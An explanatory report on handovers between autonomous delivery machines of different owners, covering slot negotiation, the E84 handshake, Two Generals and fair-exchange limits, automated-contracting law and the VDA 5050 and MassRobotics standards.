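# Coordination between autonomous machines of different owners: handovers, negotiation and how they fail

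## What a handover between machines of different owners involves

A handover is the transfer of goods from one machine to another, including the agreement on when, where and how the transfer happens. Handovers inside a single warehouse are old technology, and there one company buys the machines, writes the rules and bears every loss. Delivery robots, driverless vehicles, drones and store robots working for different companies increasingly meet at docks, on sidewalks and in the air. Besides how to line up a crate with a shelf, their owners have to settle which machine waits, who pays for the waiting and who is responsible for a crushed box.

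For example, a carrier's self-driving van might bring six crates of chilled food to a supermarket. The supermarket has a loading bay with room for one vehicle and a wheeled robot that unloads deliveries and restocks shelves between them. Nobody rides in the van or staffs the bay. The carrier owns the van and the supermarket owns the robot. "Owner" here means the company whose interests a machine serves and which answers for what it does, so a leasing firm may hold legal title to the van without being its owner. Each company also runs a fleet manager, the software that assigns jobs and routes to the robots of one owner or one site.

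### From first contact to departure

The handover begins before the van is in sight, with discovery and identification. The carrier's software has an address and an order number, and it has to find out which system at the store accepts deliveries. Then each side has to prove who it is. The store must confirm that the van carries its order, and the carrier must confirm that the robot collecting the crates belongs to the store, since otherwise anyone with a suitable robot could take the food. Both would rather reveal little else, because the van's route shows who the carrier's other customers are and the store's delivery calendar shows who its other suppliers are.

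In practice, a third company often puts the two sides in contact. Serve Robotics, an American operator of sidewalk delivery robots, says in its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*) that its robots send their presence and status to platforms such as Uber Eats and DoorDash and receive delivery requests from them. The company's Moxi hospital robots use badge readers to enter secured areas, which is about the simplest way for one company's machine to identify itself to another's building.

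Next the two sides agree on a slot, which is a place reserved for a period of time, such as the loading bay from 10:00 to 10:10. They also agree on terms, such as who unloads and what the carrier owes if the van is late. Each side has the most to hide at this stage. Its private information, which it knows and the other side cannot check, may include its deadline, workload or cost of waiting.

Suppose the bay is free at 10:00 and again at 10:20, and that waiting costs the carrier €2 a minute because other customers are expecting the van. The earlier slot is then worth €40 to the carrier. Suppose also that taking the robot off the shelves at 10:00 instead of 10:20 costs the store €30. The earlier slot is better by €10 for the two companies together, and any payment from carrier to store between €30 and €40 would leave both better off, but neither can see the other's figure.

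The two sides need a protocol, meaning public rules that set which messages each side may send and which moves it may make, in what order, and what follows from each. In a very simple protocol, the carrier sends the highest price it will pay for the early slot, and the store sends the lowest price it will accept. If the carrier's number is at least as high as the store's, the van comes at 10:00 and the carrier pays the midpoint. Otherwise the van comes at 10:20 and the carrier pays nothing. If both sides give their true limits, the price is €35.

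The protocol doesn't specify which number to send. That choice belongs to the strategy, the private rule by which a machine chooses among the moves the protocol allows. If the store's number is honest and the carrier's software sends 32 instead of 40, the price falls to €31 and the carrier saves €4. The store's software can also exaggerate, by sending 38. Each exaggeration makes sense on its own, but together they prevent a deal, because 32 is less than 38. The van then stands idle for twenty minutes, even though neither machine broke a rule or malfunctioned and both owners would have gained from an agreement.

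An agreed slot is also only as reliable as the promise behind it. A commitment is a promise with a penalty for breaking it, so a message confirming 10:00 is not a commitment if the carrier can ignore it without penalty. It becomes one if the carrier loses a €15 deposit by missing the slot. The carrier will then keep the slot if another job would bring in €10 more, but abandon it if the job would bring in €20 more.

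During the approach, the van drives to the bay and the robot leaves the shelves. The carrier's software has the van's exact position and the height of its load floor, while the store's software has the state of the bay, including whether the previous vehicle has gone and whether a pallet is in the way. Unusually, the owners' interests are closely aligned, since neither gains from a collision. But the carrier's bargaining position has weakened, because by 10:01 the van is backed into the bay and can't easily be sent somewhere else first, as it could have been at nine o'clock.

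In the physical transfer that follows, one machine has to let go when the other has hold. Each owner's sensors record only half of the event, either the weight leaving the van or the weight arriving on the robot. Custody, meaning physical control of the goods and responsibility for them, passes at some point in these seconds, but the two owners want it to pass at different times. The carrier wants it to pass as soon as a crate leaves the van, and the store only after it has looked inside the crate. With a locker between them, the two machines would not have to meet, but the goods would have to be transferred twice.

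Confirmation produces a record that both companies accept, for example that six crates were handed over at 4 °C at 10:07. The carrier's payment depends on this record, so the carrier wants a receipt at once. The store has reason to withhold the receipt until its robot has counted the crates and taken their temperature. If the connection drops after the last crate and before the receipt, the van's log shows a finished delivery and the store's log an open one, even though neither company has falsified its log.

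When the van is due to leave, the carrier wants it back on the road, but the store may want to send back empty crates or a rejected one. Another supplier's truck may have the slot that starts at 10:10, so any argument that runs past then delays a company that had no part in the agreement.

### Neighboring cases

Much of this disappears when both machines have the same owner. One fleet manager has both machines' workloads and deadlines, nobody gains by exaggerating, and the same owner bears the van's delay and benefits from the time the robot saves. Scheduling and collision avoidance can still be hard, but they are computational problems. Most sidewalk deployments are of this type. *Autonomous Delivery Robots in Dense Urban Environments* (Pelikan, Rudmark and colleagues, 2026) describes Stockholm's first fleet of unaccompanied delivery robots, run by a single operator, Starship Technologies.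 The city, the national transport agency and the other project partners were already asking for "system-level orchestration and fleet coordination" in case the numbers grow. They were also unsure who is liable when something outside the operator's control, such as an illegally placed shop sign, causes a collision. A second operator on the same sidewalk would add another set of schedules to coordinate and another party to disputes over liability.

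A handover between a robot and a person is different again, because the person can deal with problems that the protocol doesn't cover. If the robot parks a few meters off, a restaurant worker walks over to it. If the bag is too wide she turns it, and if the order number looks wrong she goes back and asks. Two machines can handle only the exceptions that their engineers planned for, unless a remote operator can help.

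Deals made purely in software, such as automated purchases of advertising space, also involve private information and strategic exaggeration, as at the loading bay, but their failures are easier to recover from. A program whose offer lapses can usually send another within milliseconds, and a database can reverse a half-finished transaction. A half-finished physical handover can leave three crates on the van, two on the robot and one on the ground, blocking the bay while the food gets warmer. Retrying takes minutes and sometimes requires a person with a trolley.

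The line is less clear where one fleet manager directs the robots of two owners. DoorDash, a large American delivery platform, operates something close to this. Muller (2026), in *DoorDash expands menu of delivery options with custom-built drone*, describes how the company's Autonomous Delivery Platform uses distance, weight, weather and traffic to assign each order to a human courier, a robot or a drone. DoorDash owns some of the machines, a ground robot called Dot and a new drone. Others belong to partners, including the drone companies Wing and Flytrex and the sidewalk robot companies Serve and Coco. Waymo (2025) announced that its driverless cars would also carry DoorDash orders in Phoenix.

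For the choice of vehicle, a common dispatcher very nearly turns these companies into one owner, since the partners' machines don't need to bargain over who takes an order. But the dispatcher still depends on what each partner reports about its machines, and each partner keeps its own costs and liability. Serve's account of its operations also describes a robot setting off "upon acceptance of an order", which suggests that the platform sends requests rather than commands. DoorDash both assigns the work and owns some of the machines competing for it. The Drone Girl's *DoorDash Air has an airline license* (2026) describes the platform as vendor-neutral, treating DoorDash's drones as one more option beside those of Wing and Flytrex. That describes how DoorDash built the system, and a partner who suspected that the easy orders went to DoorDash's own aircraft would need the assignment data to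 find out. The arrangement therefore behaves like a single fleet only while the reports are true and the partners trust the dispatcher.

### Machine-to-machine delivery in late 2026

The handover between the van and the store robot is still mostly a design exercise. Robots and drones deliver a good deal of food, but people hand it over at one or both ends, and a platform does the matching.

Serve is a fair example because it is large, with more than 2,000 sidewalk robots at the end of 2025. A robot that has accepted an order drives to the restaurant, waits outside and alerts the staff, often through the tablet they already use for deliveries. The staff then load the food. At the destination, the customer comes to the curb, unlocks the compartment with the delivery app or a code, and takes the food out. Remote supervisors help at difficult crossings, and a nearby employee fetches the robot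 if it breaks down or runs out of battery. Of the stages above, the platform handles discovery and terms, the robot handles most of the approach and the departure, and people carry out both transfers.

DoorDash's own ground machines follow the same pattern. According to *Building the Future of Autonomous Delivery*, a set of DoorDash slides for Kentucky legislators, the merchant loads both the sidewalk robots and Dot after they pull over near the door. Customers then open Dot's locked compartment through the DoorDash app. For drones, according to the slides, the merchant either passes the order to a runner or places it in an autoloader, a fixed device in or near the store from which the drone collects it.

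DoorDash told Muller that getting food from a busy kitchen into the air is a harder problem than flying. The company's new drone has six propellers and a winch that picks up orders and lowers them to customers. Browning reported in *DoorDash unveils end-to-end drone delivery system* (2026) that, as of October 1, DoorDash was still developing several loading options for different kitchens and had not started pilot flights with restaurants in Northern California. Early tests averaged under five minutes from restaurant to customer, over a limited sample of short trips.

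DoorDash handles the handover largely by owning both sides of it. When DoorDash announced its drone program in July 2026, the program's head, Harrison Shih, said the company was building the ground infrastructure, the drone and "the handoff systems that make it work together". When a DoorDash drone collects from a DoorDash loader, the problem is the single-owner one, and the restaurant's staff are the only outsiders. Companies that can afford this may well prefer it to negotiating with other owners. The supermarket in the running case can't do the same, because it receives goods from dozens of carriers and cannot buy them all.

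The closest thing to a real transfer between two companies' machines is a pilot that Serve and Wing, Alphabet's drone company, announced on October 1, 2024. According to sUAS News' *Serve Robotics and Wing Partner to Expand Autonomous Delivery* (2024), a Serve robot would collect an order at the restaurant's curb and drive it a few blocks to a Wing AutoLoader, where a drone would pick it up and fly it up to six miles to the customer. Reuters' *Serve Robotics ties up with Alphabet's unit for drone deliveries* (2024) gave the location as Dallas.

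Press accounts disagreed on which machine transfers the package. The aviation magazine Flying reported that the AutoLoader could take it from the robot on its own. In Dallas Innovates' *Serve Robotics Partners with Wing to Load Dallas Drone Restaurant Deliveries*, the robot lifts the order onto the AutoLoader. The difference determines whose equipment is moving the food when it is most likely to fall. Flying's version seems likelier, because Serve describes its robots as having a cargo bin that people fill and empty, and mentions no lifting arm.

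The pilot's outcome is harder to establish. In March 2025, Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, expected the first deployment to follow the company's launch in Dallas in the second quarter, according to MarketBeat's *Serve Robotics Q4 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*. Serve launched in Dallas in April. In May, in the first-quarter *Earnings call transcript* (2025), Kashani was still working with Wing "to kick off" the pilot and called early validation results promising. The executives' prepared remarks in August, in the second-quarter *Earnings call transcript* (2025), did not mention Wing, and neither did Serve's description of its business in the annual report for 2025. These omissions don't prove that the companies gave up on the pilot, but none of these sources records a completed delivery from robot to drone.

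Even a successful pilot would have tested only part of the loading-bay problem. The robot leaves the package at Wing's dock, which holds it until a drone collects it, so the two machines don't have to arrive at the same time. The two companies could also settle the terms in a contract long before either machine set off.

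## The physical transfer and the moment custody passes

Custody of goods is separate from ownership. The carrier in the running case has custody of the chilled food from the supplier's depot to the supermarket, but never owns it. The supplier and the supermarket agree in their sales contract when ownership passes, which may be while the van is still on the road.

A software receipt records that custody has passed, but it can be wrong. If the robot sends a receipt for six crates and the van then leaves with the sixth still on board, the carrier can bill for a full delivery even though the store is one crate short.

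### The handshake in chip factories

Chip factories have automated a similar transfer for more than twenty years. Silicon wafers travel between processing machines in closed boxes known as wafer carriers. Vehicles that hang from ceiling rails or drive along the floor set each box on a load port, a shelf with sensors at the front of the machine. The vehicles and the processing machines often come from different makers, so they need a common procedure. The industry association SEMI has provided one since 1999 in its standard E84, which it last revised in August 2023. Under E84 the vehicle and the port manage the transfer between themselves, and the factory's central computer takes no part. (VDA 5050, a message standard for mobile robots, instead connects each robot to a fleet manager.)

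The two machines communicate by switching signals on and off, usually over a short optical link. Hokuyo, which makes such links, lists eight signals for each side in the pin table on its web page *Standards and Laws*. The port's HO_AVBL and ES signals should be on before anything starts. HO_AVBL means the port is available for a handoff, and turning ES off stops the vehicle in an emergency. The other signals change in a fixed order. GCI, which makes E84 test equipment, publishes recordings of a load, in which the vehicle delivers a box, and an unload, in which it collects one. The times below are in seconds from the first signal.

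| Signal | Sender | Meaning | Load | Unload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS_0 on | Vehicle | Selects the load port | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VALID on | Vehicle | The selection is valid | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| L_REQ on (load) or U_REQ on (unload) | Port | Ready to receive a box, or has one to collect | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| TR_REQ on | Vehicle | Asks to start the transfer | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| READY on | Port | Permits the transfer | 2.8 | 3.4 |
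| BUSY on | Vehicle | Transfer under way | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| L_REQ or U_REQ off | Port | Sensors detect that the box has arrived, or has gone | 32.0 | 25.8 |
| BUSY off | Vehicle | Movement finished | 32.2 | 26.0 |
| TR_REQ off | Vehicle | Ends the request | 32.3 | 26.1 |
| COMPT on | Vehicle | Transfer complete | 32.4 | 26.2 |
| READY off | Port | Acknowledges completion | 33.0 | 26.7 |
| COMPT off | Vehicle | Has seen the acknowledgement | 33.2 | 26.9 |
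| VALID off | Vehicle | Ends the exchange | 33.3 | 27.0 |
| CS_0 off | Vehicle | Releases the port | 33.4 | 27.1 |

Two emulators stood in for the vehicle and the processing machine, so these recordings are a better guide to the order of events in a real hoist transfer than to their speed. The unload was also the first in a series of transfers, and the vehicle switched on an additional signal, CONT, together with BUSY to indicate this.

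The most important change is when the port switches off L_REQ or U_REQ, which is the closest thing in E84 to a moment when physical control passes. The earlier signals concern intentions and permissions, but this change depends on sensors. In a load, the port switches off L_REQ only once it detects the box in place.

Each side also times the other's responses. The vehicle allows the port 2 seconds each to answer VALID with L_REQ or U_REQ, to answer TR_REQ with READY, and to switch READY off after COMPT. The port allows the vehicle 2 seconds each to send TR_REQ after the port's request, to start moving after READY, and to end the exchange after READY goes off. The port also allows 60 seconds for the box to arrive or leave after BUSY comes on, and another 60 seconds after that for the vehicle to finish moving. These are the settings in the recordings, and a factory can enter others. For a series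 of transfers, GCI also lists a sixth port timer and a delay timer.

A timer that expires before BUSY comes on does little harm, because nothing has moved and the vehicle can try again. A timeout halfway through the transfer is worse. Suppose the hoist sets a box down crookedly, so the port's sensors don't confirm the placement and L_REQ stays on. When the 60 seconds run out, according to GCI, the processing machine should report an error and the port should switch HO_AVBL off but leave ES on. This makes the port unavailable without triggering an emergency stop. Earlier versions of GCI's test software didn't monitor ES during these tests and wrongly passed ports that switched off both signals. The vehicle can detect that the port has become unavailable, but the details of the alarm appear only on the processing machine's screen, so someone may have to go there to read them.

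A failed handshake can also leave the factory's records wrong. *Method, system, and storage medium for resolving transport errors* (2004), a patent application for factory software, describes a case in which the transport system retried a delivery without success, then returned the box to storage and reported its location to the production software. The production software received the report but ignored it and continued as if the box had reached the processing machine, so the port stayed reserved. The inventors reproduced the fault in a test environment and resolved it by alerting staff, cancelling the reservations and deleting the pending jobs.

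E84 also benefits from conditions that the supermarket's bay lacks. One company normally owns both machines, so neither side gains by denying that a box has arrived. The short optical link also helps with identification, because a vehicle has to be at the port to exchange signals with it. SEMI is now working on a separate handoff standard that would run over ordinary network connections, starting with factories that assemble and test chips. The proposal, SEMI's *Standards New Activity Report Form (SNARF)* (2025), adds the problems of checking that the vehicle is physically present and admitting only authorized machines, which were largely unnecessary to address in E84. A van and a store robot that communicate over a mobile network would need to solve both.

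### Why another confirmation doesn't help

Seven of the fourteen signal changes in an E84 load come after the port has detected the box. They confirm the transfer and then acknowledge the confirmation. The Two Generals problem shows that adding more acknowledgements cannot guarantee that both machines agree the transfer is complete if the link between them can lose messages.

In the usual story, two generals on opposite hills will win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The database researcher Jim Gray gave the problem its name in 1978. Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber had published a version about gangsters three years earlier.

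At the loading bay, "closing" the delivery can take the place of attacking. The carrier closes by sending the van away and issuing a bill, and the store closes by adding the crates to its stock and approving payment. No protocol can meet all three conditions for a perfect one: (1) neither side ever closes unless the other does too, (2) neither side closes if no message arrives, and (3) both sides close after finitely many messages in at least one run, such as one with a good connection.

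1. Suppose one could. Among all the runs in which both sides close, take one with the fewest delivered messages. That number is at least one, because with no delivered messages neither side closes.
2. Consider the last message to arrive in this run, and say that the carrier sent it to the store. (If the store sent it, swap the names.)
3. Now let the link fail just before that message arrives, and let it lose everything sent afterwards. The carrier has received exactly what it received in the original run, so it still closes.
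4. The store must then close as well, or the carrier would have closed alone.
5. Both sides have now closed with one delivered message fewer than the supposed minimum. That is a contradiction, so the protocol can't exist.

The proof still allows a very high chance that a message gets through. If a link loses one message in a hundred, and each loss is independent of the others, sending a receipt three times leaves a one-in-a-million chance that no copy arrives. Losses at a loading bay are probably not independent, though, since a dead radio or a steel door can block every copy. If the link comes back at 10:40, the two logs can be updated to match, but the van had to decide at 10:10 whether to leave.

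E84 has the same limit. If the optical link fails after the vehicle switches COMPT on but before the port's acknowledgement arrives, the vehicle's 2-second timer expires even though the box may be correctly placed on the port. A technician can check by looking at the port, without relying on the messages.

### When one side can stop early

Unlike the two generals, a carrier and a store may want different outcomes, and then even a perfect communication link doesn't guarantee a fair exchange. The carrier wants a signed receipt for the crates, and the store wants the crates in return for signing. An exchange is fair if both sides get what they were promised or neither does.

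Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi proved in *Relations Among Public Key Signature Systems* (1980) that two parties can't guarantee a fair exchange of signatures on a contract by following a fixed sequence of messages without a third party. At the start neither party can produce the other's signature, and at the end both can. Each message adds only to what its recipient has, so at some step one party can produce the other's signature while the other party still can't do the same. The first party can then stop and keep the signature without giving its own.

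In *On the Impossibility of Fair Exchange without a Trusted Third Party* (1999), Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner showed that a protocol for fair exchange would also solve the consensus problem, in which computers must agree on a value even though one may crash and messages may take any length of time. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson had proved in 1985 that no fixed procedure can guarantee agreement under those conditions. Without a trusted third party, then, neither side can be guaranteed to receive something in return for what it gives.

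These theorems concern digital items, and crates differ from them in useful ways. A crate can't be in two places, it takes several seconds to move, and the store can give it back. The companies can also split the exchange so that the robot signs for each crate as it arrives. If there are six crates worth €60 each, a carrier that delivers first then risks at most €60 of unsigned goods, compared with €360 if the robot signs a single receipt at the end. A store that expects another delivery next week also has more reason to sign for the last crate than a one-off customer does.

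### A broken link with both machines holding the crate

Suppose the link drops at 10:04, while the robot's forks are under the fourth crate and the van's clamps still hold it. If the van opens the clamps too early, the crate falls. If the robot pulls while the clamps are closed, it may tear the crate or damage the van. By the Two Generals argument, exchanging more "ready" and "released" messages could not have guaranteed that either both machines would proceed or neither would.

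Because both machines are touching the same object, they can coordinate by the forces they sense through it, without messages over the link. The carrier's engineers can program the van to open its clamps only when its load sensor shows that the robot's forks carry nearly all of the weight. The store's engineers can program the robot to back away only when a gentle pull meets no resistance. If a reading is unclear, both machines keep hold and wait for a person, which blocks the bay but avoids dropping the food.

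Suppose the sensors work and the fourth crate moves to the robot. The store has the crate, but the carrier still has no receipt for it. The van can keep the fifth and sixth crates until the link returns, which gives the carrier some leverage but makes the van late for the next customer. The carrier also can't tell whether the radio failed or the store switched it off to avoid signing, because its log would be the same in both cases. This is the fair-exchange problem, and an honest store faces it too, because the van could leave with two crates after collecting a receipt for six.

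### Sensors, lockers, escrow and signed logs

Load sensors give good evidence of where a crate is, but not of the condition of its contents, since warm yogurt weighs the same as cold yogurt. Each sensor also belongs to one of the two companies, so the other may not trust its readings. Both could use a scale built into the bay if someone they both trust inspects it and controls its records.

With a locker or fixed dock, the two machines don't have to hold a crate at the same time. The supermarket could install a cooled locker with two doors, where the van loads the crates from outside at 10:05 and the robot collects them from inside at 10:30. If the link fails in between, the crates stay in a known place and the locker can send its receipt later. Serve and Wing planned a similar setup in Dallas.

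If the store owns the locker, putting a crate into it gives the crate to the store, and the carrier still relies on the store's equipment for a receipt. A locker run by an independent company is closer to the trusted third party in the theorem, but that company then has custody between the two transfers and needs to accept responsibility for a broken cooler. Both arrangements add a second transfer and require space and electricity for the locker.

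In escrow, a third party holds the money instead of the goods. Before the van arrives, the store might deposit a €90 delivery fee with an escrow company, which pays the carrier when the signed receipts arrive. If the receipts don't arrive and the company refunds the store by default, the store gains from staying silent. If the company instead pays the carrier unless the store complains by midnight, the carrier gains from a delivery that nobody checks. *Optimistic Protocols for Fair Exchange* (Asokan, Schunter and Waidner, 1997) shows how a third party can act only when an exchange breaks down, which makes the service cheaper. But an escrow company can't see into the bay, so it needs evidence from a locker, a sensor or the two logs.

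Signed logs supply some of that evidence. Each machine adds a digital signature and a short fingerprint of the previous entry to every new entry, and sends a copy to the other side. An owner then can't alter an old entry undetected. The signature identifies the machine that produced an entry, but the entry may be false. If the robot and the van exchange signed entries after every crate, though, a later dispute is usually about one crate rather than six. Chip factories use a simpler version, and Hokuyo sells E84 links with built-in logging because some buyers require it.

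Crate-by-crate receipts, sensor-based release and shared logs are probably enough for a supermarket and a carrier that deal with each other every week. An independent locker or escrow company makes more sense between strangers, or for goods that cost much more than groceries.

### Whom a machine-made agreement binds

A log is useful in a dispute only if some company is responsible for what its machine did. Courts can't treat the van or the robot as a party to a contract, so the law has to attribute each message to a person or company. Some US states decided some time ago that electronic agents can form contracts. Ohio's statute, as reproduced by the legal database Trellis, allows this even if no individual was aware of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms.

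The main international text is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, adopted in July 2024 and published with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law is a template for national legislatures and has no force until a country enacts it. The Model Law covers machine-to-machine transactions (UN Information Service, 2024). Under it, a contract between the van's software and the store's software would not be invalid merely because no person had looked at it, because it was written in computer code, or because its terms depended on changing data such as the van's location.

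Article 7 determines whose action it is. If the two companies have agreed on a procedure for attributing messages, that procedure applies between them. Otherwise an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited, among other things. A bid for the 10:00 slot would therefore normally be the carrier's, even if a software supplier runs the program, although the carrier may have its own claim against that supplier. Attribution cannot be denied just because the result was unexpected. The Model Law leaves it to other rules to decide whether the carrier then owes money.

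Article 8 deals with unexpected actions and is optional for countries that enact the rest. If a party could not reasonably have expected an action its system took, the other party cannot rely on that action if it knew, or should have known, that the action was unexpected. The parties can agree on a different rule.

Article 8 protects against absurd bids much better than against moderately bad ones. In the running case's slot auction, the carrier pays the midpoint between its bid and the store's asking price. If the carrier's program loses a decimal point and bids €4,000 instead of €40.00 while the store asks €30, the price for arriving twenty minutes earlier is €2,015. The carrier could hardly have expected that, and any sensible store would recognize a mistake, so the store probably couldn't enforce the price under article 8. But if the program bids €60, the price is €45, which is €5 more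 than the slot is worth to the carrier. The store can't recognize this error because the carrier's cost of waiting is private, so the carrier would probably have to pay.

It is also unclear what a store "knows" when only its software received the bid. The drafters considered a rule on this but left the matter to judges. One suggestion was that a company's state of mind could be inferred from the design of its system and the circumstances in which it put the system into operation. UNCITRAL encourages companies to agree among themselves on how to treat unexpected actions. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a May 2026 working draft of standard clauses, which the European Law Institute had not approved.

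Under the Model Law, the legal effect of a mistaken message is easier to undo than its physical effect. The guide mentions trading platforms whose rules reverse erroneous transactions, but if a faulty "release" message makes the van drop a crate, reversing the transaction doesn't give the store its food. The guide also notes that other laws may require a company to disclose operation logs, and warns that the parties may not have access to them when a third party runs the system. A carrier and a store would benefit from settling access to the logs in their contract.

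The law also partly addresses lost confirmations. Under article 14 of UNCITRAL's older Model Law on Electronic Commerce (1996), a sender can make a message conditional on an acknowledgement, and the message is then treated as never sent until the acknowledgement arrives. If the store's acknowledgement of a booking goes missing, the carrier isn't bound by the booking, even though the store's software shows one. A judge with both logs can work this out later, but neither machine could have done so at 10:00.

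### When the risk of loss passes

If a crate falls between the van and the robot, the sales contract determines whether the supermarket still has to pay the supplier for the food, and the carriage contract determines whether the carrier has to compensate anyone for it. Risk under the sales contract often passes at a different time from physical control.

Under the UN convention on international sales (1980), if the contract involves carriage and names no particular place for handing over the goods, the risk passes to the buyer when the seller hands them to the first carrier. The supermarket would then bear the risk from the depot onward, so it would have to pay for a crate that fell at its own bay and try to recover the loss from the carrier. If the supplier has to deliver to the supermarket, the risk passes when delivery is due and the supermarket is aware that the goods are at its disposal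 there. At an unstaffed bay, that awareness could depend on whether a message reached the store's software and whether a court treats the software's data as the store's awareness.

The American Uniform Commercial Code has a similar rule for sales that require delivery at a particular destination. The risk passes to the buyer once the carrier tenders the goods there in a way that enables the buyer to take them. If the van is at the bay during the agreed slot, with its doors open and the right food on board, the supermarket may bear the risk of a crate that its robot has not yet touched. The parties can agree on another moment, and if both use machines, they have good reason to choose one that a sensor can detect, such as when the robot's forks take the crate's full weight.

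Carriage law focuses on the period when the carrier is in charge of the goods. In international road transport under the CMR convention (1956), the carrier is liable, with some exceptions, for loss or damage between taking over the goods and delivering them. The convention doesn't define delivery, so the parties could argue over whether a crate that both machines were holding had been delivered.

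It does help the store, which wants to look inside the crates before signing. The store has to report visible damage on delivery, but it has seven days, not counting Sundays and public holidays, to report damage that wasn't apparent. If it misses these deadlines, the law presumes that the goods arrived as the consignment note describes them, unless the store can prove otherwise. A local delivery would come under national law, which may set other deadlines. Under a rule like this, the robot can send a receipt for six outwardly sound crates at 10:07 and leave the temperature check for later, as long as the receipt doesn't state that the food was cold.

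## Message standards for robots from different makers

Interoperability is the ability of machines from different makers to exchange messages and act on them correctly. Without it, a warehouse that buys forklifts from one company and cleaning robots from another has to keep them in separate areas or pay an engineer to connect their fleet managers. Trade groups and standards bodies have published several common message formats. These work much better for robots from different makers than for robots with different owners. In a typical warehouse, one company runs all the robots, whatever their make, and can decide which goes first, but no company has that power over both the carrier's van and the supermarket's robot.

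### Status, intentions and agreement

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (J3216, 2025) provides a useful scale for comparing the formats. It describes road vehicles that share their state, share their intentions or seek agreement on a plan, but it prescribes no protocol. FAME, an EU-funded project on automated driving, publishes short definitions from the 2021 edition.

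At the lowest level, a machine sends data about itself and its surroundings. FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025) sums this up as "Here I am, and here is what I see." The store robot might report that it is standing in the bay. A machine can also send its planned actions, such as leaving the bay at 10:02. Under the definition in FAME's *Intent-sharing cooperation* (2025), other machines don't have to act on such a message, and each must still drive competently whatever the others do.

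Agreement requires messages in both directions. For example, the van might propose entering the bay at 10:02, and the robot might accept or reject the plan. Under FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025), the machines need the authority to agree as well as the technical ability. This is demanding when the machines have different owners, because each company has to decide in advance what its machine may agree to. *A Simple Analytical Model for Predicting Cooperative Ratio* (2026) reports that researchers have paid limited attention to this level of cooperation, even for road vehicles.

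Machines can also coordinate without reaching an agreement if one gives orders and the other obeys. J3216 has a class for this too, and FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025) gives its motto as "I will do as directed." VDA 5050, the most detailed of the warehouse standards, works largely this way.

### What robots broadcast under the MassRobotics standard

MassRobotics, a nonprofit that promotes robotics in Massachusetts, formed a working group of robot makers in 2020 and published version 1.0 of its standard in May 2021. The group consulted FedEx, Procter & Gamble and DHL, which were testing robots from several makers because no single maker's robots could do every task.

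The standard has two messages, a setup message and a status message. According to Kap Choi, a sales manager at the navigation company BlueBotics, together they contain a unique identifier, the robot's maker, model and dimensions, a timestamp, its location, speed and direction, whether it is active and available, and its destination. The destination is the only item that describes what the robot intends to do rather than its status.

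Makers don't have to share their robots' maps, which are often proprietary. Two robots' positions are comparable only if both measure from the same reference points, so the working group had to include a common reference location in the data.

Early on, the members debated whether the standard should also cover who does which task. MassRobotics reports that they left this out and started with the easiest part, so that every maker could adopt the result. The messages provide information, but each maker's own software still makes the decisions. FedEx hosted the first public demonstration in Memphis in 2021.

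Sharing positions soon proved insufficient to prevent congestion. If three fleet managers each calculate that the middle aisle is the fastest route, they all send their robots there, and the status messages only show the resulting jam. According to Choi, by 2022 the group was working on a version 2.0 with a way to communicate missions, so that too many robots wouldn't take the same optimized route at once.

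### Orders and permissions in VDA 5050

Two German industry associations, the VDA for carmakers and their suppliers and the VDMA for machinery makers, developed VDA 5050 so that one fleet manager could direct robots from many manufacturers. The current version, 3.0, is dated March 2026, and VDA (2026) announced its release on April 20.

In VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), an order is a route made of points, called nodes, and the stretches between them, called edges. The fleet manager marks each node and edge as released or unreleased. The robot may drive only on the released part, called the base. The unreleased part, called the horizon, is the fleet manager's current plan for the rest of the trip and can still change.

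For example, the store's fleet manager might send its robot a route with four nodes: shelves, corridor, bay door and bay. Another of the store's robots is still in the bay, so the fleet manager releases the route only as far as the door. The robot drives to the door and stops. Once the bay is free, the fleet manager sends an update that starts at the door and releases the last edge and node. If the update arrives early enough, the robot doesn't have to brake. A robot that is running out of released route can also request more.

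These messages travel over wireless links, and the standard uses "best effort" delivery for orders, which means that the message system doesn't check that they arrive. The designers therefore made releases irrevocable, so a fleet manager can't shorten the base and has to assume that the robot has already driven it. The manager can send a cancellation, but that may get lost too.

If the update that releases the bay is lost, the robot stays at the door. Its regular status reports include the number of the latest update it has accepted, so the fleet manager can detect the gap and resend the update. If both copies arrive, the robot ignores the duplicate. Each update must also begin at the last node the robot was allowed to reach, so a robot that has missed one update will not accept the next by mistake.

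This is a practical response to the Two Generals problem. The fleet manager and the robot can still have different information about whether the bay is free to enter, but the mismatch is always safe because the fleet manager keeps at least as much space reserved as the robot may use. A lost message causes a delay but doesn't lead to two robots being given the same space.

A robot that loses its connection keeps its order and drives on to the last released node. The message server sends the fleet manager a pre-stored notice that the connection has broken. The fleet manager can work out the farthest point the robot may have reached, but can't tell whether the robot is there yet. If that point is in a narrow corridor, the stopped robot may block other traffic.

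Version 3.0 adds zones for robots that plan their own routes between nodes. Some zones only set a speed limit or a direction of travel. In a RELEASE zone, a robot needs permission to enter:

1. The robot adds a numbered access request to its status report. It has to do this even if its order already includes released nodes inside the zone.
2. The fleet manager grants the request, rejects it or puts it in a queue. A grant can have an expiry time, which the fleet manager can extend.
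3. The robot acknowledges the grant and enters. If no answer arrives in time, it stays out.
4. While it is inside, the robot keeps the granted request in its status report. It removes the request after leaving, which tells the fleet manager that the zone is free.

The fleet manager can revoke a grant, but it has to treat the grant as valid until the robot acknowledges the revocation. If a grant expires or the fleet manager revokes it while the robot is in the zone, the robot stops, continues or leaves by an evacuation procedure, depending on the zone's settings. By default, it stops and reports an error. The zone may therefore still be occupied after the grant expires.

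In a COORDINATED_REPLANNING zone, the robot needs the fleet manager's permission for its path. It sends the path as a curve and may send several alternatives as separate requests. The fleet manager decides which to allow, and the robot picks one of those and withdraws the rest. It needs new permission to change its path inside the zone. Outside such zones, robots can still share their planned paths with the fleet manager, which can use them to manage traffic.

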